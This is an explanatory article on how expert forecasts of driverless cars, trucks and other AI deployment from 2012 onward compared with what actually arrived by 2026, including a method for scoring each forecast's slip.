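# Expert forecasts of when AI would be widely deployed in vision and transport, and how they fared from 2012 to 2026

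## What a deployment forecast says and how to score it

Since the early 2010s, company leaders and researchers have predicted when driverless cars, automated trucks, delivery drones, shops without cashiers and software that reads medical scans would arrive. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so we can measure how far off experts were when they said that artificial intelligence (AI) would be in wide use by a certain year. Most of the difficulty is in working out what each expert said would happen, where, and on what scale.

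Engineers have imagined self-driving cars since the 1930s. Rinehart (2024), in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, traces the modern race to a prize contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, first held in 2004. None of the 15 entries finished the 142-mile desert course, and the best managed about 7 miles. A Stanford car won a year later, and in 2007 the contestants had to drive 60 miles in an urban setting, obey traffic laws and merge with other vehicles. Google hired members of the Stanford team in 2009, and in 2010 the *New York Times* revealed that the company's cars were driving themselves in ordinary traffic.

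Progress in image recognition also encouraged forecasts. In 2012 a neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, the best-known contest in labelling photographs. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Software that could learn to tell dog breeds apart could perhaps also learn to spot a cyclist or a tumour. Forecasts with specific dates soon followed. Rinehart lists several carmakers and technology firms that settled on a date around 2020, along with a *Business Insider* projection of 10 million autonomous vehicles on the road by that year.

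### Forecasts, goals and promises

A capability forecast is about when a system will be able to do a task, while a deployment forecast is about when it will be in use, by whom and on what scale. "We will have self-driving cars by 2020" could be either. A car may be able to cross a city by itself but still cost too much to run as a taxi, lack a permit, or work in only one suburb. So a capability forecast can be correct even if the deployment forecast based on it is wrong.

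In 2016, John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving vehicles would provide the majority of rides on Lyft's network by 2021, as The Conversation reports. This forecast is unusually easy to check because it specifies a share, a network and a year. It did not come true, and by 2021 Lyft had sold its self-driving unit.

Most public statements are less clear, partly because forecasts are easily confused with goals, promises and sales targets. A forecast reports what the speaker believes will happen. A goal is what the speaker is working towards, and it can be sensible even with a one-in-five chance of success. A promise commits the speaker to somebody who may act on it, for instance by paying in advance. A sales target is a number that a company sets to push its staff or attract investors, and managers may well set it above what they expect to reach.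 Missing any of these is a failure of some sort, but only a missed forecast is evidence that the speaker's beliefs were wrong. The same sentence in a talk could be any of the four, and speakers seldom say which they mean.

### What counts as driverless

The usual vocabulary comes from an engineering standards body. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and a human must supervise it throughout. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within set limits. At Level 5 it needs none anywhere that a typically skilled person could drive. (Level 3, in between, allows the human to stop watching the road but requires them to take over on request.)

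The "set limits", which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the places, speeds and weather in which the system is designed to work. They often matter more than the number of the level. SAE International points out that shuttles on enclosed tracks at airports have run at Level 4 for decades, so a forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" with no limits attached was already true when it was made. Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* quotes Gill Pratt, then chief executive of the Toyota Research Institute, as saying that nobody in the car or computing industries was even close to Level 5. A forecaster who is optimistic about Level 4 can therefore agree with one who is pessimistic about Level 5.

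A level also describes what the makers designed the system to do, which may differ from how they are using it. Test cars usually carry a safety driver, an employee on board who can take over or stop the car. Under SAE International's rules, a car designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even if a safety driver sits in it on every trip. A company can therefore truthfully report a fleet of Level 4 cars even if none of them has ever moved without an employee inside.

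A robotaxi is a hired car that carries passengers with no human driver on board. It may still have help from a distance. Remote assistance means that staff elsewhere advise or instruct a driverless vehicle when it is unsure. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over; a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to go on. The car still does all the driving. If the distant person steers and brakes, that is remote driving, which SAE International does not class as automation at all. (Whether a car with remote assistance deserves the name "driverless" is a live dispute.)

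### Four milestones

Between a laboratory result and ordinary life a system passes four milestones, and a forecast should make clear which of them it is about.

The earliest stage is a demonstration, in which the system does the task once or a few times in conditions its makers chose. In a supervised pilot, it does the task routinely in real conditions with a person ready to step in, such as the safety driver in a car or the doctor who checks each scan a program reads. An unsupervised public service is open to ordinary customers and has no such person on hand, though it may operate only within narrow limits. Wide use means that the system does at least a tenth of the activity concerned in a country. This threshold is a convention, and it is low for forecasts worded as "most" or "everyone", but it does exclude a service that runs in only a few neighbourhoods.

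Chris Urmson's career illustrates the gaps between a demonstration, a public service and wide use. He led the Carnegie Mellon University team that won DARPA's urban contest, a demonstration, in 2007, and then ran Google's self-driving car project. In *How a driverless car sees the road* (2015), a TED talk, Urmson recounted that the project lent cars to 100 Google employees for daily use in 2013. They received two hours of training and were told to pay attention, but one man, travelling at 65 miles an hour, turned round to get a laptop out of his bag so that he could charge his phone. Urmson concluded that drivers grow less reliable as the technology improves, and that the project should aim to do without them. The project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, thirteen years after the contest, but as of December 2026 driverless cars are not yet widely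 used.

Much of the difference between a supervised pilot and an unsupervised service lies in the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to decide whether a system is safe. Urmson showed his audience an example from Mountain View, California, where Google's cars had met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road. The cars slowed down and handled the situation, but a failure would have mattered little because there was a safety driver on board.

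### Rules for keeping score

Scoring a forecast starts with restating it as a checkable claim that specifies the system, its operating limits, the scale of use, the place, and the deadline. If the forecast has more than one reasonable reading, each reading needs its own score.

A forecast's horizon is the time from the year it is made, *m*, to the year it names, *d*, or *d* − *m*. Its slip is the time from *d* to the year the event happens, *e*, or *e* − *d*. The slip is negative if the event comes early. The horizon is worth recording because a five-year slip is a very poor result for a one-year forecast but a respectable one for a thirty-year forecast. When a forecaster gives a range, such as five to ten years, the fair choice for *d* is the later date.

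Many of the forecast events have not happened. For these, the slip is the delay so far, which is a minimum. Leaving them out would understate the errors of the forecasters who were furthest wrong. Suppose that three forecasts all fell due at the end of 2020. One event came two years late, another came four years late, and the third had still not happened by the end of 2026. Dropping the third gives an average slip of three years. Counting it at its minimum of six years gives an average of at least four years, and that minimum will rise until the event happens. The median is four years however late the third event is, so it is the safer summary.

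Even a carefully worded forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster was if it gives only a date. Someone who says "2020" may mean that the event is nearly certain to happen by then, or that it is as likely as not. In the second case, an honest, skilled forecaster should miss half the time. Nobody can tell from the date alone whether a miss was due to bad luck or bad judgement.

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored, usually with the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the event fails to happen, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.81, one of 50 per cent scores 0.25 and one of 10 per cent scores 0.01. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* but announces *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)²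 + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the score on average. Over many forecasts, one can also check whether the events a forecaster called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. Attaching a probability to a vague claim such as "self-driving cars will be here" makes it no easier to score than attaching a date.

Forecasters can use a collection of slips to make new predictions as well as to score old ones. With it they can take the outside view, which means forecasting from how long similar projects took rather than from the current project's plan.

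### A son's driving licence

Urmson closed the TED talk, in March 2015, by discussing how soon the technology would come out. He said it was "hard to say" because the problem was so complicated. But his elder son was 11 and would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years. "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," he said, to laughter and applause.

The forecast had a horizon of four and a half years, so it was due in September 2019. Other accounts differ by a few months. In November, SFist (2015) put the boy's sixteenth birthday three and a half years away, which implies about May 2019. The difference hardly matters given the size of the delays described below.

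Taken literally, Urmson's statement about his son not needing a licence was a goal. According to The Optimist Daily's *Should you hope your child never has to drive a car* (2015), Google's monthly report on the project that year described it as his "goal" and gave no timeline for a public launch. Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) called it his motivation, and Urmson said there that the team was still figuring out how to bring the technology to market. He missed the goal and seems to have given it up before the date arrived. By April 2018 he was running another company, Aurora, and Aupperlee (2018), in *Aurora CEO Chris Urmson says self-driving tech too important not to succeed*, reported that he "had hoped" his son would not need a licence and found the approaching learner's permit "absolutely terrifying". If the statement was a goal, there is no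 slip to measure, and we can't infer anything about Urmson's judgement from the miss, since he never said how likely success was.

Many people still heard a forecast. ITPro's headline, *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020*, states a prediction and doesn't mention a hope or goal. MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self-drive cars by 2020* reported that the technology would be "standard on roads within five years". Urmson was partly responsible for this reading, because he gave the goal in answer to a question about timing. When asked in the autumn of 2015 when such a car might be on sale, he gave his son's age and repeated the goal, which Levin (2015), in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*, took to indicate four years.

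For the son's city, the forecast might be that a resident could get around town in a driverless car by September 2019. Mountain View, where the project was testing its prototypes, can stand in for the family's home town. No such service existed there in 2019. Waymo's *New Silicon Valley service area* (2025) announced the start of rides in Mountain View and its neighbours on 11 March 2025, at first for a select group of customers, as Government Technology reported. By that date the forecast was five and a half years late and the boy was 21. A stricter judge might wait for November 2025, when Waymo extended the service across the Peninsula and onto freeways, as Mountain View Voice's *Waymo announces expansion across the Peninsula and onto freeways* (2025) describes, because a resident can more easily do without a driving licence if the taxis also serve other towns. That would make the forecast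 a little over six years late. Either way, the service took somewhat more than twice as long to arrive as the forecast allowed. If Urmson had put the chance at 20 per cent, his Brier score for the miss would have been 0.04; at 90 per cent, it would have been 0.81.

Read as a forecast for the country, it has not come true. Wide use is the closest milestone, but it is a generous one, because most teenagers would still want a licence if driverless cars did a tenth of American driving. As of December 2026 they do far less than a tenth, so the slip is at least seven years and growing. Fore (2026), in *The end of the driver's license*, reports that Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, expects nobody to have a licence in "15 or 20 years". Uber stands to gain from that future, and Macdonald is counting on bicycles and public transport as well as driverless cars. If he is right, the slip on this reading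 will be 22 to 27 years.

Urmson soon distinguished between city and country himself. In March 2016 he told an audience the wait for self-driving cars might be three years or thirty, and The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016) explained that it would depend on where you live. In a 2019 *Slate* interview, quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected driverless cars in "a handful of cities and towns" in about five to ten years. By November 2025 Waymo was operating in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, so that forecast came true within its range. He also said it would take 30 to 50 years for them to be everywhere. That range ends in 2069, and he gave no odds.

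## Driverless-car forecasts from 2012 to 2019 and what existed on their dates

Urmson's remark about his son was one of dozens of forecasts that companies, officials and analysts made about driverless cars in the 2010s. The sample below comes from forecasts that made the news. Reporters favoured bold dates and were less likely to cover an engineer who expected little before 2030, so the sample can be used to judge the dates the public heard, but not the accuracy of the average expert. It excludes Tesla because the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, made enough forecasts to need a separate discussion. Where a speaker said "by 2020", the deadline is taken as the end of 2020, the more generous reading.

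### Google and Nissan, 2012 and 2013

On 25 September 2012 California's governor, Jerry Brown, rode to Google's headquarters in a self-driving car to sign a law that let companies test such cars on the state's roads. Mountain View Voice (2012) reported that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said at the event that you could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would be able to "experience this". Brin said a "broad subset" of Google's employees would try the cars within a year, and the general public would get the technology "several years after that". Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, covered the event for the Associated Press and gave a looser forecast, that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade.

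Brin's forecast for employees held up, since Google lent cars to 100 of them in 2013. His five-year deadline for the public passed in September 2017. By then some families near Phoenix were trying the cars with a Google employee at the wheel, and if that counts as experiencing them, Brin was right again. If he meant riding without a driver, the public had to wait until October 2020, three years past the deadline. The ten-year version was more accurate, since people could hire a driverless taxi two years before that deadline, although nobody could buy a driverless car.

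Brin acknowledged that the software handed control back to the driver in construction zones and that the cars had driven only "about 50,000 miles or so" without an intervention that mattered for safety. He called that distance "not good enough".

Eleven months later Nissan (2013) announced that it would be ready with "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020", at realistic prices, and that it aimed to offer the technology across its range within two vehicle generations. Carlos Ghosn, the chief executive, called this a commitment and compared it to his 2007 pledge to sell a mass-market electric car by 2010, which Nissan had met with the Leaf. The comparison is weak because engineers in 2007 already knew how to build an electric car, and Nissan had to make one cheaply in large numbers, whereas nobody in 2013 knew how to build a car that could safely do without a driver.

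"Autonomous Drive" was also Nissan's own term, from before SAE International published its automation levels. The cars Nissan was showing that week could keep to a lane, change lanes and avoid collisions on a highway. If Nissan meant only this, it kept its word, because by 2020 it was selling cars that did about as much under a driver's supervision. But Nissan's announcement also offered old and disabled people "true independence and mobility for all". That requires a car that can drive without a human driver, and by that standard Nissan is at least six years late.

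### Ford, Lyft and Baidu, 2016

On 16 August 2016 Mark Fields, Ford's chief executive, told an audience in Silicon Valley that Ford would be "mass-producing vehicles with full autonomy in five years – driver not required", according to WardsAuto. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals. In its press release, which Electrek (2016) reprinted, Ford more cautiously stated an "intent" to have a high-volume Level 4 car for ride-sharing in 2021. Level 4 implies set limits, which Fields did not mention. Raj Nair, the chief technical officer, said that private buyers would have to wait several more years, until costs came down. Ford was then tripling its test fleet to 30 cars.

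Ford scaled back its plans well before the deadline. In 2019 Fields's successor, Jim Hackett, said, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", according to Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* Bryan Salesky ran Argo AI, the start-up building Ford's driving system. He wrote that the 2021 car would work in only one area of a city, at a capped speed, and would not be for sale. This reduced version did not go into driverless service.

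A month after Ford's forecast, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides by 2021, in an essay on the future of transport quoted in IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*. Two of his other forecasts later drew less attention. CNNMoney's *Lyft's 10-year plan* (2016) reported that he expected all of Lyft's rides to be driverless in ten years, or by September 2026. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Lyft's President Says Car Ownership Will 'All But End' in U.S. Cities*, reported his forecast that private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025.

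According to Digital Trends, Zimmer expected driverless cars to start on fixed routes in 2017 and then move into low-speed areas, with human drivers working alongside them for five to ten years. The tipping point would come once driverless networks gave "better service at a lower cost", so the forecast depended on a price that nobody had yet achieved. The claims for 2021 and 2025 failed. Lyft still relies on human drivers, and most households in big American cities still own a car.

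Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, gave several dates for driverless cars in 2016. In June Wang Jing, the senior vice president in charge of its driving project, said it would mass-produce autonomous vehicles within five years. Korosec (2016), in *Baidu Wants to Bring Self-Driving Cars to the Masses by 2021*, called this an escalation of the company's ambitions, which already included a shuttle on public roads by the end of 2018, on a limited route at first. Later that month Baidu's president, Zhang Yaqin, told Xinhua that the company aimed to commercialise the technology in three years and mass-produce it in five (Beijing Review, *Baidu to Produce Driverless Cars in Five Years*, 2016). In September the finance chief, Jennifer Li, repeated both figures as the company's goal.

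Cendrowski (2016), in *Baidu Again Promises Its Driverless Cars Are Coming Soon*, took Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, to mean 2018 for a first vehicle and 2020 for mass production, but counting from the day Li spoke gives 2019 and 2021. If a company keeps repeating "three years", its deadline moves without an announced delay. In October 2017, Baidu committed to calendar years in a deal with the carmaker BAIC. Dou (2017), in *Baidu, BAIC Team Up to Mass Produce Level 4 Autonomous Cars*, reported the targets as Level 3 production by 2019 and Level 4 mass production by 2021. Yet in March 2018, Li told China Daily (2018) that fully autonomous vehicles might take three to five years to reach highways and urban roads, which extended the window to 2023.

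The shuttle was nearly on schedule. In July 2018 Li watched the hundredth Apolong, a 14-seat minibus with no steering wheel or driver's seat, come off a production line in Xiamen. But Baidu intended it for airports and tourist sites, which are much easier to drive in than public roads.

### General Motors, and orders for cars

General Motors (GM) set the tightest deadline. On 30 November 2017 its president, Dan Ammann, told investors that "if we continue on our current rate of change" the company would be ready to deploy driverless cars "in large scale, in the most complex environments, in 2019". Edelstein (2017) reported in *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* that Cruise, the start-up GM had bought in 2016, was already running a trial service for its employees in San Francisco. Auto Service World's *GM eyes 2019 for autonomous vehicles* reported that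 the launch would be commercial and "at scale", with no human backup driver.

Ammann's forecast is hard to refute because it was conditional. When 2019 passed without a launch, GM could say that the rate of change had slowed. But there was evidence against the forecast when he made it. Two days earlier, Cruise had given reporters rides in San Francisco, and CGTN's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US in 2019* mentions that the cars had trouble with double-parked vehicles and traffic cones, which are common in a dense city. The investors also heard that a robotaxi business might outgrow GM's existing one and that a ride would cost less than a dollar a mile by 2025, down from about $2.50. Cruise opened a small driverless service in San Francisco in 2022 but never reached the scale Ammann had described, and GM later closed it.

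Waymo preferred to announce vehicle orders. In March 2018 Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said it would build up to 20,000 electric I-Pace cars for Waymo in the first two years of production. The cars would join the driverless fleet from 2020 and serve "a potential one million trips per day", which is 50 trips a day for each car, or one about every 29 minutes around the clock. Two months later FCA US (2018), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, announced up to 62,000 minivans for Waymo, with deliveries to start late that year. FCA had already delivered 600, and Fortune (2018) noted that Waymo gave no details of the terms. Uber had also said it planned to buy up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos between 2019 and 2021.

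Waymo's order was for "up to" a set number of Jaguar I-Paces, so it could buy far fewer without breaking a promise. That makes the order weaker evidence than it looks, even though a company seems to put money behind an order in a way it doesn't with a speech. At the end of 2022, Waymo's whole fleet was still in the hundreds. Three years later it had a few thousand cars and was carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers a week, while a million trips a day would have meant seven million a week. Jaguar has stopped making the I-Pace, so the order will never reach its maximum.

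### Forecasts from outside the industry

The *Business Insider* projection of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 was too low by its own definition, though it often appears in lists of failed predictions, including one by Gizmodo Australia, which dates it to 2016. The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* explains that the projection covers any car that can speed up, slow down and steer itself "with limited or no driver interaction", which includes Level 2. Carmakers sold 11.2 million cars with Level 2 features in 2020 alone, according to Canalys' *Level 2 autonomous driving Q4 2020 and full year 2020* (2021). That was 78 per cent more than in 2019, so another 6.3 million must have been sold that year.

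*Business Insider*'s analysts wrongly expected cars that could handle a whole journey without help to debut in 2019, with a human behind the wheel for legal reasons. They were right that cars with nobody at the wheel would not arrive in large numbers until well after 2020.

According to Automotive Fleet, Juniper Research, a British market-research firm, forecast that almost 20 million fully autonomous vehicles would be on the world's roads by 2025, about 1 per cent of the total, and that sales to consumers would take off in 2021. Fewer than ten thousand existed at the end of 2025, so the forecast was too high by a factor of at least 2,000.

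Britain's chancellor, Philip Hammond, said on television in November 2017 that the objective was to have "fully driverless cars" in use by 2021 with no safety attendant on board, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms driverless cars to be tested on UK roads in 2018* (2017). Three days later the government wrote in its Budget paper that it "wants to see" such cars on British roads by then. Pinsent Masons' *Budget 2017* (2017) quotes this line next to a plan to let companies test without a safety operator. This was a goal, and the government controlled only the legal part of it. By December 2023 the transport secretary was talking about 2026.

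Two projections from 2017, both for 2030, are the only ones here about national use. The Boston Consulting Group's (BCG) "conservative estimate" was that shared, driverless electric cars would account for 23 to 26 per cent of all miles driven in the United States, according to METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017). BCG expected people to switch because of the lower cost, with the price of a mile falling from about $1.20 to about 50 cents for a typical car owner in Chicago. It expected the shift to begin by the early 2020s in cities of more than a million people, and doubted that the service would ever pay in small towns.

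BCG got the start date and the places right, but the mileage it forecast looks out of reach. Its lower figure is 800 billion miles a year. At the end of 2025, American robotaxis were giving roughly half a million rides a week. At ten miles a ride, which is a generous assumption, that makes 260 million miles a year. To reach BCG's lower figure by 2030, the service would have to grow about 3,000-fold, or about fivefold every year for five years.

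RethinkX, an independent research group, went much further, projecting that driverless electric taxis would carry 95 per cent of American passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval, and that the number of passenger vehicles would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030. Electric Cars Report's *Driverless Electric Vehicles Will Dominate Roads by 2030* includes the approval condition in its text but not in its headline. The condition matters because the United States has never approved driverless cars all at once; states have let companies in one at a time. RethinkX also projected that by 2021 a ride would cost a quarter to a tenth as much per mile as buying a new car. In 2021, the Phoenix area was the only place in the United States where the public could buy a driverless ride.

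### The cautious forecasts

Some forecasts were more cautious. In February 2013 the Insurance Information Institute, an American trade body, expected truly autonomous vehicles to take 15 to 20 years to populate the country's roads. That range ends in 2033 and still looks reasonable. Miao Wei, China's industry minister, said in 2018 that large-scale commercial use was eight to ten years off, when Baidu's Robin Li was suggesting three to five. Most car executives in 2015 thought a commercial autonomous car was at least a decade away, according to Fortune (2015). They were right about cars sold to the public, but five years too pessimistic about driverless taxis.

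Quartz quotes Gill Pratt as saying that nobody was close to Level 5. He gave no year, so his remark has no score, but it has held up because every driverless service running at the end of 2025 had operating limits.

Honda said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020. It released the car in Japan in March 2021, but leased only 100 of them. A Gizmodo Australia retrospective that year congratulated Honda on being only three months late, and also highlighted a 2017 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey expected Level 4 vehicles to appear "in the next five years", in specific places and for specific uses, and warned that proving them safe might take years because they would face so many uncommon situations. Waymo's Phoenix service fits that description closely.

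### The scores

| Who | When | What they claimed | Due | What existed then | Slip so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Brin) | Sept 2012 | People can experience driverless cars | Sept 2017 | Trial rides with a safety driver | 3 years |
| Google (Brin) | Sept 2012 | Commercially available | Sept 2022 | Robotaxis for hire; no cars for sale | 2 years early for hire; at least 3 years late for sale |
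| Insurance Information Institute | Feb 2013 | Truly autonomous vehicles populate US roads | 2033 | Not yet due | – |
| Nissan (Ghosn) | Aug 2013 | Several "Autonomous Drive" models | 2020 | Level 2 models | None if Level 2 counts; otherwise at least 6 years |
| Juniper Research | 2015 | Almost 20 million fully autonomous vehicles | 2025 | Under 10,000 | At least 1 year |
| *Business Insider* | 2016 | 10 million cars with self-driving features | 2020 | Over 17 million, nearly all Level 2 | None |
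| Baidu (Wang) | June 2016 | Shuttle on public roads | 2018 | 100 minibuses for enclosed sites | Partly met |
| Ford (Fields) | Aug 2016 | Mass-produced car for ride-hailing, no driver | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers | At least 5 years |
| Lyft (Zimmer) | Sept 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless | Sept 2021 | Trials with safety drivers | At least 5 years |
| Lyft (Zimmer) | Sept 2016 | Car ownership all but over in big US cities | 2025 | Most households own a car | At least 1 year |
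| Baidu (Jennifer Li) | Sept 2016 | Driverless car commercialised | Sept 2019 | Test cars | About 3 years |
| Baidu (Jennifer Li) | Sept 2016 | Mass production | Sept 2021 | Small trial fleets | At least 5 years at carmakers' volumes |
| BCG | Apr 2017 | 23–26% of US miles | 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| RethinkX | May 2017 | 95% of US passenger miles | About 2030, if approved | Not yet due | – |
| McKinsey | 2017 | Level 4 cars in limited areas | 2022 | Waymo in Phoenix, since 2020 | 2 years early |
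| Honda | 2017 | Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | None | 3 months |
| British government | Nov 2017 | Cars with no operator on UK roads | 2021 | Trials with safety drivers | At least 4 years |
| GM (Ammann) | Nov 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in several dense cities | 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers | At least 7 years |
| Waymo and Jaguar | Mar 2018 | Up to 20,000 cars | 2022 | A fleet in the hundreds | At least 4 years |
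| Miao Wei | Mar 2018 | Large-scale commercial use in China | 2028 | Not yet due | – |

### What was on the road

At the end of 2018, the year Baidu and many others had aimed for, Waymo had just begun to sell rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, usually with a safety driver in the car. It had also been testing some cars with nobody in the front seat, and in March 2018 Jaguar Land Rover described it as the only company doing so on public roads. That same month, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In late 2019, according to Autocar, Waymo was writing to its Phoenix customers to say that cars would soon arrive without a safety driver.

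At the end of 2020, the Phoenix service had been open to the public without safety drivers for about twelve weeks. It covered one group of suburbs and was the only service of its kind in the United States. Supervised automation had spread much further. Canalys found Level 2 features in 30 per cent of new vehicles sold in the country in the last quarter of the year, which put supervised automation past the one-tenth threshold for wide use, measured by new sales.

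Little changed in 2021, the year that the largest group of forecasts had targeted. Gizmodo Australia described the Level 4 cars of Waymo, Cruise and Baidu as out "in limited testing capacity", which slightly understates Waymo's progress but is fair to the others. In August 2022, Baidu began charging for rides with no employee on board in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing.

By the end of 2025 Waymo was running driverless taxis in Phoenix and four other American urban areas, and Baidu and its rivals ran similar services in several Chinese cities. Companies had promised roughly this for 2018 to 2021, but with far more cars. GM had told its investors to expect such a service in 2019. A forecast of 2025 would have been quite accurate, except that other companies ran the services.

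Several of the forecasters had given up by then. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 to Aurora, the company Urmson was running. Lyft sold its own to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021, five months before most of its rides were supposed to be driverless. Rinehart attributes both sales to the pandemic, which pushed ride-hailing firms to cut costs. Argo AI's backers, Ford and then Volkswagen, withdrew in 2022, which Rinehart blames on the soaring cost of continuing. He cites an estimate from that year that the industry had invested at least $160 billion in total. Spending on that scale makes it hard to believe that the forecasts were only publicity.

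### Where the forecasts went wrong

Twelve of the twenty forecasts in the table come from companies that meant to build, buy or run the cars. Nine of those twelve named a date within five years, compared with three of the eight forecasts from outsiders. The nine short-range company forecasts had a median horizon of four years and, if we count Baidu's shuttle as on time, a median slip of at least four years. The typical wait was therefore about twice as long as the company had said, or longer, which is close to the result for Urmson's forecast about his son.

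The forecasts missed on capability, scale, or both. GM missed its 2019 date and Ford its 2021 date because neither had a car that could safely work without a driver in the places it had named. Baidu's first deadline and Brin's five years failed for the same reason, but both companies had such cars about three years later. Waymo's orders failed only on scale. By the time the Jaguars were due, its cars could work without a driver in one metropolitan area, but it couldn't run them cheaply in many places. Juniper's forecast of 20 million vehicles missed on scale by far the most. Zimmer's first forecast missed on both capability and scale, because the driverless cars that existed in Phoenix in September 2021 weren't Lyft's and could not have served most of its customers.

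When forecasts of what driverless cars would be able to do were missed, the delay has mostly been a matter of years. The delays in wide deployment are still growing, and for the largest claims nobody can yet say whether they will reach ten years or forty. The forecast of "driverless cars by 2020" came true in Phoenix, but most people in the world still have none on their own streets.

The claims that came close were narrow. Honda named one level of automation and one car. McKinsey limited its forecast to particular places. Korosec reported that Urmson had said Google wanted to commercialise the technology by 2020, and Waymo did so in a single area twelve weeks before the end of that year. Baidu promised a shuttle on a limited route and produced one for even more limited places. Brin's best forecast was about Google's own staff. This is partly because smaller claims are easier to satisfy,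 but a forecaster who has to name the place and the use must also think about what the machine can't do yet.

Some narrow forecasts also failed. Salesky had limited his forecast for Ford's 2021 car to one area of one city at a capped speed, and he was looking only two years ahead, but the car still did not arrive.

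## Trucks, delivery drones and shops without cashiers

Salesky's forecast was narrow and still failed, which is some evidence against an argument that many engineers and investors accepted in the 2010s. They expected AI to spread first in simple settings. A machine can't operate unsupervised on a city street until it can cope with cyclists, double-parked vans and people who step off the kerb without looking. With fewer kinds of situation to handle, they reasoned, a company has less to teach the machine and less to test, so it should be able to remove the human sooner. It can then earn money there while it works on harder settings.

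Trucks on motorways, delivery drones and shops without cashiers were favourite examples of simple or controlled settings. A motorway has no crossings, hardly any pedestrians and no oncoming traffic. A drone above the rooftops encounters almost no obstacles. In a shop, the company owns the building and chooses the lighting, shelves, camera positions and how customers enter.

Earlier successes also supported the argument. The airport shuttles had run at Level 4 for decades, and Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy machinery, had been supplying mines with driverless haul trucks since 2008. But a mine is simple in several ways, because its owner keeps the public out, sets the speed limit and can stop all the traffic if a truck breaks down. It wasn't obvious which of these conditions mattered most.

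### Trucks: from Daimler's prototype to Texas

In July 2014 Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, demonstrated the Future Truck 2025, which drove itself along a closed stretch of German motorway at up to 80 kilometres an hour. A driver stayed on board but could turn the seat away from the wheel and do paperwork. Daimler thought a production version was possible by about 2025 if governments changed their traffic laws. At the end of 2025, the company was selling trucks that steered and braked under a driver's supervision (Level 2), so the forecast is at least a year late. Its American subsidiary, Torc, aims to launch driverless trucks in 2027.

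Otto, a start-up that Uber had just bought, gave a bolder demonstration in October 2016. One of its trucks carried about 50,000 cans of Budweiser 120 miles down a Colorado interstate while the driver sat in the sleeping compartment. Otto had chosen the route, police cars escorted the truck, and the driver drove at both ends of the trip. Uber closed its truck programme in 2018. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard, and lists Waymo and the start-ups Starsky Robotics, Locomation and Embark among those that gave up on trucks. Paxton judges that the truck companies failed "even more dramatically" than the car companies of the same era, which is the opposite of what the argument implies.

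Aurora, Urmson's company, kept going but pushed back its launch date. In July 2021, when it announced plans to go public, it expected to start a driverless truck service in late 2023. By November 2022 it was aiming to launch "by the end of 2024" (Aurora, 2022), and a year later it still considered itself on schedule (Aurora, 2023). In autumn 2024 it moved the date to April 2025 and planned to start with a single truck between Dallas and Houston, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*.

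Aurora met that last date, at the end of April 2025. A few weeks later PACCAR, which had built the truck, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though it said the truck did not need the observer. How late the service was, compared with the 2021 forecast, depends on whether a truck with an observer at the wheel counts as driverless. If it does, the service came 16 months late. Otherwise, the better date is the summer of 2026, which makes the delay about two years and seven months. Aurora (2026) announced on 29 July that it had deployed a second fleet, built on a different make of truck, with nobody behind the wheel.

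The number of driverless trucks has stayed small. In October 2025 Urmson told analysts to expect ten by the end of the year, according to TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Aurora reached ten in December. According to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the company then cut the fleet in early 2026 to free trucks for testing new routes and to prepare for the next model. The letter also gave a target of more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, which had become 200 by July.

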